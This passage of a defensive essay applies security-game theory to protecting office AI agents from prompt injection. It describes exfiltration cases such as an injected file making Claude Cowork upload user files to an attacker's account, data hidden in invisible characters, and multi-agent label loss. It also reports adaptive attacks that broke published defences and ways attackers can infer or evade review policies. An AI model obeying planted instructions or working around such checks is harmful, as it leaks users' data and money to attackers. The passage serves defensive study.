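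Both advantages depend on the rule closing every route to the same harm. Suppose the theft of a customer list causes a loss of 6, and an attacker could send the list out by email, through a shell command or in the web address of an image, as in EchoLeak. If the owner closes two of these routes, the attacker uses the third and the loss is still 6. A detection probability of one half on all three routes would lower the expected loss to 3. An incomplete set of rules fails for the same reason as always checking only the two most dangerous tools.

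The benefit of a fixed restriction has to be weighed against the legitimate work it blocks. Suppose one unit of loss is $1,000, so a fraudulent payment costs $10,000. Sandboxing the shell then lowers the worst-case loss by 1.14 units, or $1,140 per attack. If the sandbox blocks one legitimate command a day and an employee spends $10 worth of time on a workaround, the sandbox pays for itself as long as the agent would otherwise carry out an injected instruction at least once every 114 days.

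Suppose the owner also forbids all email to outsiders. With that target gone and the shell sandboxed, the worst case falls from 1.98 to 1.48, which saves about $500 per attack. But if the agent answers 40 outside emails a day and each answer saves $10 of an employee's time, the ban costs $400 a day. It is worthwhile only if attacks come on at least about four days in five, while the sandbox is worthwhile at far lower attack rates.

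These figures are invented, but the difference between the two cases is general. A shell can still do most of its work when commands that need the network are blocked, but an email agent that can't write to outsiders loses most of its use. Checks, including random ones, are for actions like sending those emails, which are risky but too useful to block.

Rules can still decide which of those actions need a check. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026) note in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that earlier rule-based defences lowered task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%. They argue that the comparison with undefended agents was unfair because the defended agents worked entirely alone, while undefended agents would in practice ask a person to approve each consequential action. They instead had the software ask for approval only when an action broke a rule about where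 its data came from.

On AgentDojo with OpenAI's o3-mini, an agent that asked about every consequential action needed 48 approvals in total for the tasks it completed. Tracking the origin of data reduced this to 32. An agent that also knew the rules and planned around them needed about 17 and completed a similar share of tasks. The share of tasks finished without any approval rose from 24% to 59%.

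One way to reduce approval requests was to ask about data instead of actions. If a trusted colleague's email lists ten jobs, a person can approve the email once and let the agent do all ten. The person then has to see everything in the email that the agent will see, including hidden text. Kolluri and colleagues also assume that the person stops every attack that reaches them, which the experiments on reviewers contradict. Reducing requests is still useful, because the same reviewers can check a larger share of those that remain. *Architecting Secure AI Agents* (2026) adds that restrictions can give people and models narrower, better-defined questions than whether a page of raw text is an attack.

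### An agent that reads outside email and replies to it

Answering a stranger's email with information from the company's files is the office agent's hardest job for any fixed rule to handle. The job needs all three properties in Meta's rule. Meta suggests three remedies for a similar assistant: read only mail from trusted senders, withhold private data, or send only to trusted recipients unless a person has approved the draft. For an agent that answers customers, the first would exclude new customers, the second would leave many questions unanswered, and the third would require a person to approve nearly every reply.

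CaMeL does not resolve this either. The plan can fix the recipient as whoever sent the email, but in an attack that person is the attacker. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues examine a request to reply with whatever information the sender is asking for. Even if the sequence of tool calls is fixed, a hidden instruction can make the agent look up additional confidential material and encode it in the reply in invisible characters. A person who approves the draft may see only a polite answer. A program can strip out invisible characters, but it will have more trouble with a secret written in ordinary words.

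A narrower rule helps more than a ban. After confirming who the sender is, the owner can give the model that drafts replies only the incoming email, the public price list and that customer's orders. However the email is written, the draft cannot contain another customer's data, because the model never had it. This again reduces the loss from an attack, but by restricting information instead of commands.

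Suppose this is enough for 32 of the 40 daily replies, and that an attack through one of them causes a loss of at most 0.5. The other eight need wider access to company files, and an attack there could still cause a loss of 6. The reviewer has time to read six replies a day and catches 70% of the attacks in them.

| Policy | Chance of review where the loss is 6 | Detection | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
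| Wide access for all 40, six read at random | 0.15 | 0.11 | 5.37 |
| Wide access for eight, six of them read at random | 0.75 | 0.53 | 2.85 |
| Wide access for eight, all of them read | 1.00 | 0.70 | 1.80 |

The rule provides most of the protection. The lottery is needed only because the owner has time to check six of the eight replies, so two more checks would make it unnecessary. An attacker can ask an unusual question to reach the group with wider access, but people read the replies in that group. As with payments, replies beyond the reviewer's capacity have to wait.

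### Where restrictions fail

A restriction protects only against the actions it actually blocks. In September 2026, Anthropic described four incidents in which a misconfiguration connected models to the open internet during cybersecurity tests, although the models had been told they were in a simulation without internet access. An owner can test for such errors daily by running a harmless program inside the sandbox that tries to reach an outside server.

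The parts of a sandbox that a company builds itself deserve the most suspicion. Anthropic reports that standard isolation software held up across its products, but a network traffic filter it had written itself failed. The filter let Claude Cowork, an agent for office work, contact only approved addresses, which had to include Anthropic's own servers. A malicious file contained instructions and the attacker's account key, and the agent uploaded the user's files to the attacker's account on those servers, which the filter allowed because the address was approved. Anthropic now also checks that each request carries the user's own session token.

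Isolation can also hide an agent from the company's security team. Cowork ran in a virtual machine (a simulated separate computer), and customers found that their monitoring software could not monitor activity inside it. Anthropic lets administrators retrieve event logs afterwards but acknowledges that this is not live monitoring.

CaMeL's labels can also miss leaks. When a command that depends on a secret changes a variable, the interpreter marks that variable as secret. Garby and colleagues show that if the command does not run, the variable keeps its public label, even though its unchanged value can reveal the secret. An attacker could use this to learn whether an account balance is above a certain amount.

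Labels can also disappear when one agent hands work to another. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. One agent read the database, a second wrote the summary into a request, and a third received that request as its user's instructions. An instruction planted in the database thus became part of a trusted request, and the third agent also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider. Sending the data separately from the instructions prevented this. In tests on five models, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time with no defence, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and never with the data kept separate. Separating the data reduced task completion on AssetOpsBench by a further 3.2 percentage points.

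Even a complete set of boundaries must permit the actions the agent is supposed to take, and an attacker can exploit those. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) notes that credentials may give an agent access to a system without establishing which actions it is authorized to perform there. Foerster and colleagues put a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement, and their screen-reading agent clicked it and went to the attacker's site. The planner had allowed for cookie notices, so the agent never left its plan.

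In both successful attacks on Garby and colleagues' agent, the user had asked the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file, and the attacker had replaced the file's contents. The agent paid the wrong person even though it read the file and used the tool that the task required. A rule could prevent this only by stopping the agent from paying any bill from a file. Someone who compared the account number with the one on the previous bill might notice the change, so these payments still need review after every other restriction is in place.

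## What attackers can learn about the policy

The standard security game assumes that the attacker knows every tool's exact coverage and picks the attack with the highest expected payoff. Coverage gives the attacker the odds that an action will be reviewed, but not which actions the program will select. Kim and colleagues call full knowledge of an audit policy unrealistic, though they expect outsiders to learn parts of it, such as whose work tends to get rechecked. They leave weaker, more realistic attackers to later work.

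### Attackers who do not know the odds

Knowing the odds of a check helps an attacker far more under some policies than others. In the five-tool example with perfect reviewers, suppose an attacker who knows nothing about the policy attempts a payment, the largest prize. If the owner always checks payments and the shell, this attacker causes no loss, while one who knows the rule uses email and causes a loss of 6. Under the optimal random policy, both cause an average loss of 3.12, because attacks on the four covered tools are equally profitable. The fixed rule does better as long as fewer than 52% of attackers know it. When uninformed attackers picked a tool at random, the break-even share was 15%.

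An attacker can easily discover a fixed rule, since one delayed payment and one email that went straight through would be enough to suggest it. If monitoring is random and covers 69% of payments and 48% of emails, an attacker would have to observe about 80 actions of each kind to tell the two rates apart by the usual statistical standards. The attacker would gain nothing from learning the difference, because both attacks have the same expected payoff.

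Watching also takes time and may expose the watcher. Bo An and colleagues (2013) add this to the game in *Security Games with Surveillance Cost and Optimal Timing of Attack Execution*. The attacker starts with a belief about the coverage and updates it after each observation, which has a fixed cost. The attacker stops watching when another observation is not expected to improve the choice of target enough to justify that cost. In the paper's experiments, defenders who planned for such an attacker did considerably better than those who used earlier methods.

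A partly informed attacker can be worse for the defender than a fully informed one. In the Coast Guard example, the guard is at target 1 on five days in eleven, and the defender gets 2.27 because a fully informed attacker goes to target 2. An attacker who watches for five days and treats the observed frequency as the true probability has a 58% chance of seeing the guard at target 1 on two days or fewer, and will then attack target 1. The defender's average payoff falls to 1.32, not much more than the 1.16 that the maximin policy guarantees against any attacker.

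The defender may also not know whether the attacker can see the policy. *Solving Stackelberg Games with Uncertain Observability* (Dmytro Korzhyk, Vincent Conitzer and Ronald Parr, 2011) gives the attacker a fixed probability of seeing it. An attacker who sees the policy best-responds to it, while one who doesn't has to anticipate it, as in a simultaneous game. The paper's algorithm alternates between a Stackelberg solver and a Nash solver until it finds a policy that allows for both possibilities. This uncertainty matters little when a reviewer can open any single action and the attacker makes one attack, because the Stackelberg coverage is usually right for the simultaneous game too.

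### Attackers who choose imperfectly

An attacker who knows the odds may still choose badly. *Quantal response*, which Richard McKelvey and Thomas Palfrey introduced to game theory in 1995, replaces the best response with a set of probabilities. If U(i) is the attacker's expected payoff from tool i, the attacker chooses that tool with probability

P(i) = exp(λU(i)) / [exp(λU(1)) + exp(λU(2)) + … + exp(λU(n))].

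The parameter λ measures how rational the attacker is. At λ = 0, the attacker picks every tool equally often. As λ grows, the probabilities approach the best response. Each extra unit of payoff makes a tool exp(λ) times as likely to be chosen, or 1.65 times when λ is 0.5. λ depends on the payoff units, so an owner who switches from thousands of dollars to dollars has to divide it by a thousand. PROTECT used this model for attackers in the port of Boston.

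The table shows the average loss in the five-tool example, with two perfect checks per task.

| λ | Always payment and shell | Optimal random policy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.40 | 2.89 |
| 0.1 | 2.96 | 2.91 |
| 0.5 | 4.83 | 2.98 |
| 1 | 5.68 | 3.03 |
| Best response | 6.00 | 3.12 |

The random policy starts to do better at λ ≈ 0.09. At that value, the attacker is only about 1.7 times as likely to choose email, where an attack is worth 6 to the attacker, as a payment that a reviewer is certain to stop. Randomizing therefore does better even when attackers have only a slight tendency to avoid the checked tools.

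An owner who knew λ could tailor the policy to it. At λ = 0.5, coverage of 0.74 for payments, 0.65 for the shell, 0.49 for email and 0.12 for file edits lowers the average loss from 2.98 to 2.92. But if the attacker best-responds, this coverage raises the loss from 3.12 to 3.52. Tailoring is not worth the risk without good data on attackers, and the largest search of GitHub found only 43 hidden attacks in more than a year.

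Quantal response also fits the careless attackers poorly. It predicts that an attacker with no skill will spread attacks evenly over the tools, but most of the copied injections on web pages come from a few dozen templates, whose targets were chosen by the people who wrote them. An owner can learn more about this group by counting which tools the templates target than by estimating λ.

### What an injection attacker can observe

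An attacker can privately test attacks against some of the same defences the target uses. They can subscribe to the same model, install the same coding agent and often buy the same injection detector. Because these tests never touch the target's systems, its staff cannot detect them. If the agent's code is public, the attacker can also read its instructions and the names of its tools, as the person who attacked Google's Gemini CLI evidently did.

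A company's review policy is harder to learn. Companies normally don't publish their coverage figures, lists of approved payees or reviewers' habits, and an outsider has no replica of the accounts department to practise on. Default settings are an exception. If a product asks for approval before every payment by default, an attacker can assume that most customers have kept that setting.

Delays also reveal the policy. An attacker can send the office agent harmless questions and time the answers. An answer that arrives in twenty seconds did not wait for a reviewer, while one that takes hours probably did. Harmless questions carry no risk for the sender, so a patient attacker could collect the 80 observations of email within a few weeks. The owner could hide the signal by sending all replies on the hour, but this would make the service slower.

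An attacker knows a theft has succeeded when the data reaches their server. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may have ignored the text, a filter may have removed it or a reviewer may have refused the action. Attackers can narrow down the cause by testing the injection on their own copy of the agent. If it nearly always works there but fails at the company, something specific to the company probably stopped it.

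### Attacks tuned to a published defence

An *adaptive attack* is designed or tuned against the particular defence in place. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked 12 published defences, using the method they thought most likely to work against each. For most of these defences, the originally reported attack success rates were near zero.

All four methods follow the same loop of proposing an attack, scoring the result and revising the attack. Three were automated, and the fourth was an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attackers had ample computing power. Depending on the test, they could see the model's internal workings, its output probabilities or only its answers. Ten of the defences target prompt injection. RPO and Circuit Breakers mainly target *jailbreaks*, in which users themselves try to get forbidden content out of a model.

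| Approach | Defence | Success of automated adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Extra instructions to the model | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching | Above 95% |
| Extra instructions to the model | RPO | 96–98% |
| Training on known attacks | Circuit Breakers | 100% |
| Training on known attacks | StruQ | Every case tested |
| Training on known attacks | MetaSecAlign | 96% |
| Separate detector | Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | Above 90% |
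| Separate detector | PIGuard | 71% |
| Hidden test of the input | Data Sentinel | Every case tested |
| Hidden test of the input | MELON | 76%, or 95% with full knowledge of the defence |

Fixed attacks had been far less successful on the AgentDojo benchmark, working as little as 1% of the time against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, and 2% of the time against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants collectively succeeded in every scenario.

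The MELON defence runs the agent a second time with a different, hidden request and looks for tool calls that appear in both runs. Attackers who knew nothing about the defence still succeeded 76% of the time, so keeping the method secret prevented only another 19 attacks in a hundred.

Nasr and colleagues tested whether a defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take. In the detector tests, the automated attacker received the detector's confidence score after every try, which a stranger emailing a company would not get. They warn against comparing the percentages across defences, because the tests differed. They still recommend detectors as one part of a defence, because detectors stop unsophisticated attacks. None of the 12 defences was a sandbox, a fixed plan like CaMeL's or a human reviewer, so the experiment provides little evidence about those.

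### Public competitions and transfer between models

Competitions show what many people can achieve with feedback and a financial motive. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that the company Gray Swan ran with the UK AI Security Institute from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Almost 2,000 participants competed for a share of $171,800 in prizes, making about 1.8 million attempts on agents built on 22 models. The agents had simulated tools and rules to follow in 44 scenarios. About 62,000 attempts succeeded, or roughly one in 29, and every model broke its rules in every type of scenario.

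Attacks using text planted in outside data succeeded in 27.1% of sessions, compared with 5.7% for attacks made by talking to the agent directly. For forbidden actions, such as misusing a tool, the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The participants chose which method to use, so some of the difference may come from the scenarios in which they used each.

The organizers then picked 4,700 of the successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. A single attempt made the models break the rules in 20% to 60% of the scenarios, and with ten attempts most models broke them in nearly all scenarios. These rates are high partly because the organizers had selected attacks that had already worked.

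An attack *transfers* if it works on a model other than the one it was made for. In *Current State of AI Agent Security*, a talk on the competition, Zou said that 15% to 50% of attacks transfer to other models. Attacks that had beaten the more robust models transferred best, and models from the same developer tended to share weaknesses. One template, with only the harmful request changed, worked in 58% of the scenarios on one of Google's models and in 33% on models from Cohere and Meta.

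Transfer between models makes rehearsal more useful, because an attacker who does not know which model a company uses can develop an injection against a robust public one and send the company only the finished version. Transfer also weakens the case for using a second model as a monitor, because an attack that fools the agent has a fair chance of fooling the monitor too, especially if both come from the same developer.

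Gray Swan's next competition required attacks to succeed without the user noticing anything in the agent's answer, a condition that matters for human oversight. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) report in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* that 464 participants made 272,000 attempts on 13 models in 41 scenarios and succeeded 8,648 times. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall rate of 3.2% was close to the previous year's 3.4%, but both the models and the rules had changed, so we can infer little about progress from the comparison.

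Dziemian and colleagues also published 95 attacks that worked on the open model Qwen but on none of the closed models, so attacks do not always transfer between models. These 95 do not show how often transfer fails, since the researchers presumably released them because they were harmless to commercial products.

### Success rates in late 2026

The most detailed recent figures from a developer are in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, published in September. Anthropic released a successor, Fable 5.2, in November. One test covers 37 scenarios and uses 1,804 attacks from Gray Swan's competitions that were chosen because they transferred well. The table gives the probability that at least one attack succeeds within a given number of attempts.

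| Model | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 15 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

Among other developers' models, Gemini 3.7 Flash had the lowest attack success rate, 9.2% after 15 attempts, and most were between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's models ran without their special protections against injection. The comparison leaves out models that competitors had attacked directly, because attacks work unusually well against the model they were made for. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded mostly when it operated a computer through its screen, at 4.1% after 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% for coding and none for ordinary tool calls.

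These rates are far lower than those from a year earlier. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that attacks on that model in an earlier Gray Swan test had a success rate of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If the attempts had been independent, a hundred of them would have produced at least one success 99% of the time, so some scenarios must have been much harder to break than others.

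All these attacks were fixed in advance, but Anthropic also uses Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan that learns from each result. Gray Swan trains it on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then runs it on newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts at each. In 2026, Gray Swan trained a stronger version for longer and on more varied attacks. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded against models that reason before answering. The *probes* in the last column are detectors that inspect what a tool returns before the model acts on it.

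| Model | Earlier attacker | Stronger attacker | Stronger attacker, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 56.87% | 12.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9.70% | 86.87% | 34.09% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 90.93% | 18.21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.30% | 19.47% | 15.76% |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 rose from under 3% to 91% between the two tests, although the model did not change. An owner who relied on results from the earlier attacker would have chosen Opus 5 over Fable 5.1 for its resistance to injection, but the stronger attacker reversed that ranking. That attacker still broke Fable 5.1 at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios, even with probes. Coding had looked solved in February, when Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 attempts in a coding test, according to VentureBeat.

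Anthropic calls the stronger Shade a stress test because real attackers usually do not know the target's setup and risk discovery with each attempt. This is true of a stranger emailing one company, but it fits less well when the target is an open-source project with a public configuration or a popular product that the attacker can install at home. The figures are best read as results for an attacker who has practiced at length on an accurate copy of the target.

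The Fable 5.1 results also depend on an older model, Opus 4.8, which answers any request that a safety filter flags as possible hacking. In the stronger test, the filter sent it about 64% of the requests. Every successful attack went through Opus 4.8, and none succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. An owner therefore has to test the whole product, because the model named in the contract may not be the one that processes the attacker's text.

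Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 in web browsing by reusing attacks made against an older model. Without safeguards, 2.64% of attempts succeeded. With auto mode on, none did in 110 scenarios with ten attempts at each. Nobody had tuned those attacks to auto mode, so the zero is comparable to the near-zero rates that Nasr and colleagues found in the original papers on the 12 defences.

Other published results are harder to use. VentureBeat's *Anthropic's browser agent got hijacked 31.5% of the time before safeguards engaged* notes that OpenAI's April 2026 document for GPT-5.5 covered only known attacks on connectors, which link the model to outside services. A company that wants to compare suppliers will often have to run its own tests.

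### Switching tools and disguising the attack

An attacker who learns about a defence can respond by *switching* to a tool with less review, or by *disguising* the attack so that the check misses it. Standard security games model switching, but they treat the effectiveness of each check as fixed, so they don't include an attacker who spends a month making a check less effective. Threat screening games let the attacker choose from a list of methods, but the screener has to know every method on the list and how well each check works against it.

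The five-tool example shows how much this omission matters. When reviewers catch 70% of the attacks they see, the optimal coverage holds the average loss to 4.09, and the attacker gains nothing by switching tools. If the attacker can make fraudulent payments look so ordinary that reviewers catch only 30% of the ones they see, the loss from an attack on payments rises to about 7.5, and reviewing every payment would only reduce it to 7.0.

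The owner gains more by changing what the check relies on. For example, a reviewer who calls the supplier on a known number does not have to judge whether an invoice looks genuine.

*Toward a Dynamic Stackelberg Game-Theoretic Framework for Agentic AI Defense* (Han and Zhu, 2025) models disguised attacks as a game in which a user tries to jailbreak a chatbot over several turns. The defender commits to accepting, rejecting or redirecting each request, and the attacker sees that response before writing the next message. Nobody can solve the full game because the number of possible messages is unlimited. The defending program instead explores messages similar to the current one and blocks those that would lead to a jailbreak. The goal is to reach a point where small changes in wording no longer help the attacker.

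This protects only against nearby variations, and a creative attacker may start from a very different attack. The game also depends on the attacker seeing every reply, which is true of a chatbot user but rarely of someone who plants text in an email. The game does not cover how to divide reviewers among tools.

An owner can keep the standard calculation for allocating monitoring but choose its inputs more carefully. The figure for an automated check's effectiveness should come from a test in which the attackers could adapt. If the only available figure comes from a fixed set of attacks, the results for Opus 5 are a reason to assume a much lower one. Adaptation affects reviewers' effectiveness less, because an attacker cannot practice against them in private, though an invoice that fools one accounts department will probably fool others.

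### Defenders who learn from attacks

A defender who does not know what attackers want might try to learn it from their attacks. Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Nika Haghtalab and Ariel Procaccia (2015) study this in *Commitment Without Regrets*. In each round the defender commits to a policy, and an attacker of some type best-responds to it. The types can arrive in any order. The defender's *regret* is its total loss minus the loss it would have had with the best single policy, chosen in hindsight.

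Balcan and colleagues first reduce the infinitely many possible policies to a finite list. They put two policies in the same group if switching between them wouldn't change which target any type of attacker chooses. The best policy in a group is always at or very near a corner of the region the group forms, so the list only needs to include policies at or near the corners. A standard learning method then gives more weight to the policies on the list that would have done well so far.

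With n targets, k types of attacker and T attacks, regret is at most on the order of √(n²kT log(nk)) if the defender learns each attacker's type after the attack. If the defender learns only which target was attacked, the bound is on the order of nk·T^(2/3)·log^(1/3)(nk). Both bounds grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per attack falls towards zero as T increases.

The average regret falls slowly, though. With five tools, three types of attacker, and losses scaled so that the largest is 1, and ignoring constant factors, the first formula guarantees an average regret below 0.1 only after about 20,000 attacks, and the second only after about nine million. These are worst-case guarantees, and learning would often be faster. But an agent that meets one hidden attack every eleven months has almost nothing to learn from. A large provider that sees attacks on thousands of customers' agents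 has more.

The method also requires the agent's owner to list the possible types of attacker and their payoffs in advance. The owner then has to find out about every attack, including those the reviewers missed, and may have no way to do so. Suppose 100 attacks come through payments, with coverage of 0.69, and 100 through file edits, with coverage of 0.22. Reviewers who recognize every attack they check will find 69 in payments and 22 in file edits. An owner who goes by these counts will conclude that payments are attacked about three times as often and will move still more review there.

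Dividing each count by its detection probability corrects the error, since 69/0.69 and 22/0.22 are both 100. The correction works only for tools with some coverage. The optimal policy never checks the calendar, so the owner would learn nothing about attacks there without auditing the log or occasionally checking the calendar just to gather information.

A patient attacker can also mislead a defender who learns from attacks. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Jiarui Gan and colleagues, 2019) studies an attacker who responds to each policy as if it had different payoffs. The attacker's best pretence usually leads the defender to adopt the maximin policy, which the defender could have calculated without observing any attacks.

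In the Coast Guard example, if the defender learns the attacker's true payoffs, it sets coverage of target 1 at 5/11 (about 45%), and the attacker earns 0.36 at target 2. If the attacker instead behaves as if the game were zero-sum, the defender raises coverage of target 1 to 52%. This leaves target 2 less protected, so the attacker earns 0.56 there and the defender's payoff drops from 2.27 to 1.16. No other pretence can earn the attacker more, because any policy that gave the attacker more than 0.56 would leave the defender with less than the 1.16 it can always secure.

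Gan and colleagues propose that the defender commit in advance to how it will use whatever it learns, so that an attacker can no longer get the policy it wants by responding falsely. They give an efficient method to calculate the best commitment when the possible attackers are known, and a rougher method for when they are not. An owner who uses the maximin policy from the start does not need either method.

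Counts of past attacks are easier to corrupt. Someone could email the office agent fifty clumsy instructions to alter files, expecting the reviewers to catch many of them. An owner who follows the counts would then move review from payments to file edits, and the attacker could follow with a careful attack on payments. Counting fifty copies of the same text as one attack removes most of the effect. The owner can also set a minimum level of coverage that applies regardless of the counts. If coverage of payments never falls below 0.6 and the reviewers are perfect, the average loss from an attack there is 4, even if the decoys change the rest of the policy.

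## Deterring attackers who lose little when caught

Checks reduce losses by stopping some attacks and possibly deterring others. Police forces and transport agencies rely heavily on deterrence, which depends on what attackers lose when caught.

Suppose an attacker gains v from an undetected attack, loses P if caught, and spends c on each attempt. At a detection probability of d, the attacker expects (1 − d)v − dP − c, so an attack is unprofitable when d is at least (v − c)/(v + P). For a fraudulent payment with v = 10 and c = 0.1, the defender needs a detection probability of 0.495 if P = 10, and 0.99 if P = 0.

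Inspection rates in several of the earlier examples can be low because of this penalty. On the Los Angeles Metro, a 1.5% chance of inspection is enough because the fine is $100. In the single-target example from Kiekintveld and colleagues, 75% coverage is enough because a caught attacker loses 10. If that attacker had nothing to lose, only full coverage would be enough.

The next table applies the formula to the office agent, with perfect reviewers and an attacker who gains whatever the company loses.

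| Tool | Coverage that deters if P = 10 | Coverage that deters if P = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| Shell | 0.44 | 0.99 |
| Email | 0.37 | 0.98 |
| File edit | 0.28 | 0.98 |
| Calendar | 0.16 | 0.95 |
| Checks needed per task | 1.74 | 4.89 |

The owner's two checks per task would make every attack unprofitable if the penalty were 10, but with no penalty the owner would have to check nearly everything. If reviewers catch only 70% of attacks, the penalty must be at least 4.1 to deter payment fraud, even when the owner checks every payment.

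Someone who plants text on a web page usually faces almost no penalty if the attack is caught. They can publish the page from a throwaway account, and they may live in another country and never contact the company. When a reviewer refuses an injected payment, the company has lost nothing and has little reason to pay for an investigation. The police would have little evidence to work with.

Attempts also cost little. If one unit is $1,000, as in the earlier sandbox example, c = 0.1 means $100 per attempt, far more than the cost of sending an email. *PIArena* (2026), a platform for testing injections, includes an automated attack that takes about eight seconds per test case and, within one or two rounds of revision, gets past most of the defences tested. At $1 per attempt, the deterrence threshold for payments would be 0.9999.

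Better training can make a working injection harder to find. *SecPO* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) trained the open model Qwen3.6-27B on strong injections. An automated attacker with 800 attempts per task then succeeded in 8.8% of the test scenarios, compared with 78.8% against a version trained by an earlier method. But the attacker can make those attempts in private and loses only computing time when one fails.

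Some attackers do have something to lose. An employee who plants an instruction in a shared document may lose a job, a supplier may lose a contract, and a thief who needs a bank account to receive the money may lose the account. The owner can count on deterrence for these people, but should not assume it works on strangers.

### Trying again

An attacker who loses nothing by failing can repeat the attack. The optimal policy for the five tools gives payments a detection probability of 0.69 (0.688 before rounding). If each attempt faces an independent draw, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − 0.688ⁿ, which is about 0.85 for five attempts and 0.98 for ten. The first success takes 3.2 attempts on average, so the attacker spends 0.32 to gain 10.

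The expected loss of 3.12 that the policy guarantees is therefore per attempt, so ten fraudulent payment requests would cost the company about 31 on average. Even at a detection probability of 0.99, an attacker who made 69 attempts would have about a 50% chance of succeeding at least once.

A defender can change this by acting on the first detection. Suppose the program blocks a sender once a reviewer finds one fraudulent request, and holds the sender's later requests until the reviewer has decided on the earlier ones. To get any payment through, the attacker then needs the first attempt to succeed, which has a probability of 0.31. An attacker who continues until caught will get (1 − d)/d, or 0.45, payments through on average.

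| Response to a detected attack | Attempts | Chance of at least one success | Average successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 0.98 | 3.12 |
| Block the sender | Up to 10 | 0.31 | 0.45 |
| Block the sender, but the attacker has five identities | Up to 10 from each | 0.85 | 2.26 |

Blocking is a weak deterrent, as the last row shows, because new email addresses are nearly free and an attacker can return under another name. In the deterrence formula, the penalty for being blocked is the cost of a new identity. If the agent accepted invoices only from suppliers that had passed a check, and passing it under a false name cost an attacker 1, the threshold for payments would fall from 0.99 to 0.90. Blocking can also punish a genuine supplier if an attacker planted the text in a comment on that supplier's website.

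Stopping the task after a detection also reduces losses when one injection requests several payments. If it requests five and the program blocks only the payments a reviewer has selected, an average of 1.56 succeed. If the program instead makes the payments one at a time and cancels the rest after a detection, the average is again 0.45. Stopping the task doesn't recover payments already made or prevent the attacker from planting the instruction again.

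The largest gain comes when the company that makes the agent repairs the flaw for every customer. Suppose an attacker sends the same injection to 1,000 companies, each of which detects it with probability 0.69. Without a shared repair, about 312 attacks succeed. If the attempts come one after another and the first detection leads to an immediate repair everywhere, an average of 0.45 attacks succeed. If the repair takes effect only after another 20 attempts, the average is 6.7. An attacker can reduce this protection by sending all 1,000 emails within a minute, before anyone has reviewed the first.

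### When attempts are not independent

The formula for repeated attempts assumes that each attempt's chance of success is independent of earlier failures. This is nearly true when payments are chosen for review at random and reviewers catch every fake one they see, but it is false when reviewers see every payment and recognise only some disguises. A reviewer who has refused one fake invoice will probably refuse an identical one.

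Jailbreak research has the same problem. *The Great Pretender* (2026) gives each harmful request its own hidden success rate and treats repeated attempts as independent only once that rate is fixed. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) uses a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for probabilities, to describe how the rates vary. If the attacker picks a new harmful request at random each time, the attempts are independent and the simple formula applies, but repeated attempts at the same request succeed less often than it predicts.

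The table applies this to an attacker who reuses one disguise. Every row has an average detection probability of 0.69. The middle row uses a beta distribution in which most disguises either nearly always work or nearly always fail.

| What determines detection | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 10 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| A new random draw each time | 0.31 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| A hidden rate that varies by disguise | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
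| The disguise alone, which always works or always fails | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.31 |

An owner who judged two policies by a single attempt would rate them equal, though one might be much better against repeated attempts. A random policy gains some of the same protection if it keeps its first draw when a request is repeated, as suggested earlier. But the advantage lasts only while the attacker reuses the same disguise. If the attacker chose a new disguise for each attempt, the values in all three rows would return to 0.85 and 0.98.

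Attackers can also learn from failure. *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms* (Kurakin, Karande and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated attacker that Google DeepMind built from teams of AI agents. Each agent tests injections and sees how close each one came to working. Agents share notes with their teammates and can look up other teams' best attempts. The program also keeps a library of strategies, with examples that worked, that later searches can start from. In tests on Gemini and several open models, resistance to the attacks fell considerably as the attacking model became more capable.

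Even a stranger who gets much less feedback may learn something. If the attacker learns enough from each failure to lower detection by five percentage points, the probability that at least one of five attempts succeeds is 0.93 instead of 0.85. A company also gains less by exposing an injection, because the attacker can adapt another from the library instead of starting again.

### Choosing the punishment

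Some defenders can decide how severe the penalty is. In the version of the security game that Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, introduced, a hospital audits its employees' access to patient records. It chooses both the probability of auditing each target and a punishment x between 0 and 1. An employee who violates the rules on target i expects

pᵢ(Uᵃ(i) − x) + (1 − pᵢ)Uᵘ(i),

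where pᵢ is the audit probability and Uᵃ and Uᵘ are the employee's payoffs from an audited and an unaudited violation. The hospital pays a cost of ax whether or not it catches anyone, because harsh rules create a fearful workplace. The idea that a society should balance the cost of punishment against the cost of detection comes from the economist Gary Becker's work on crime in 1968.

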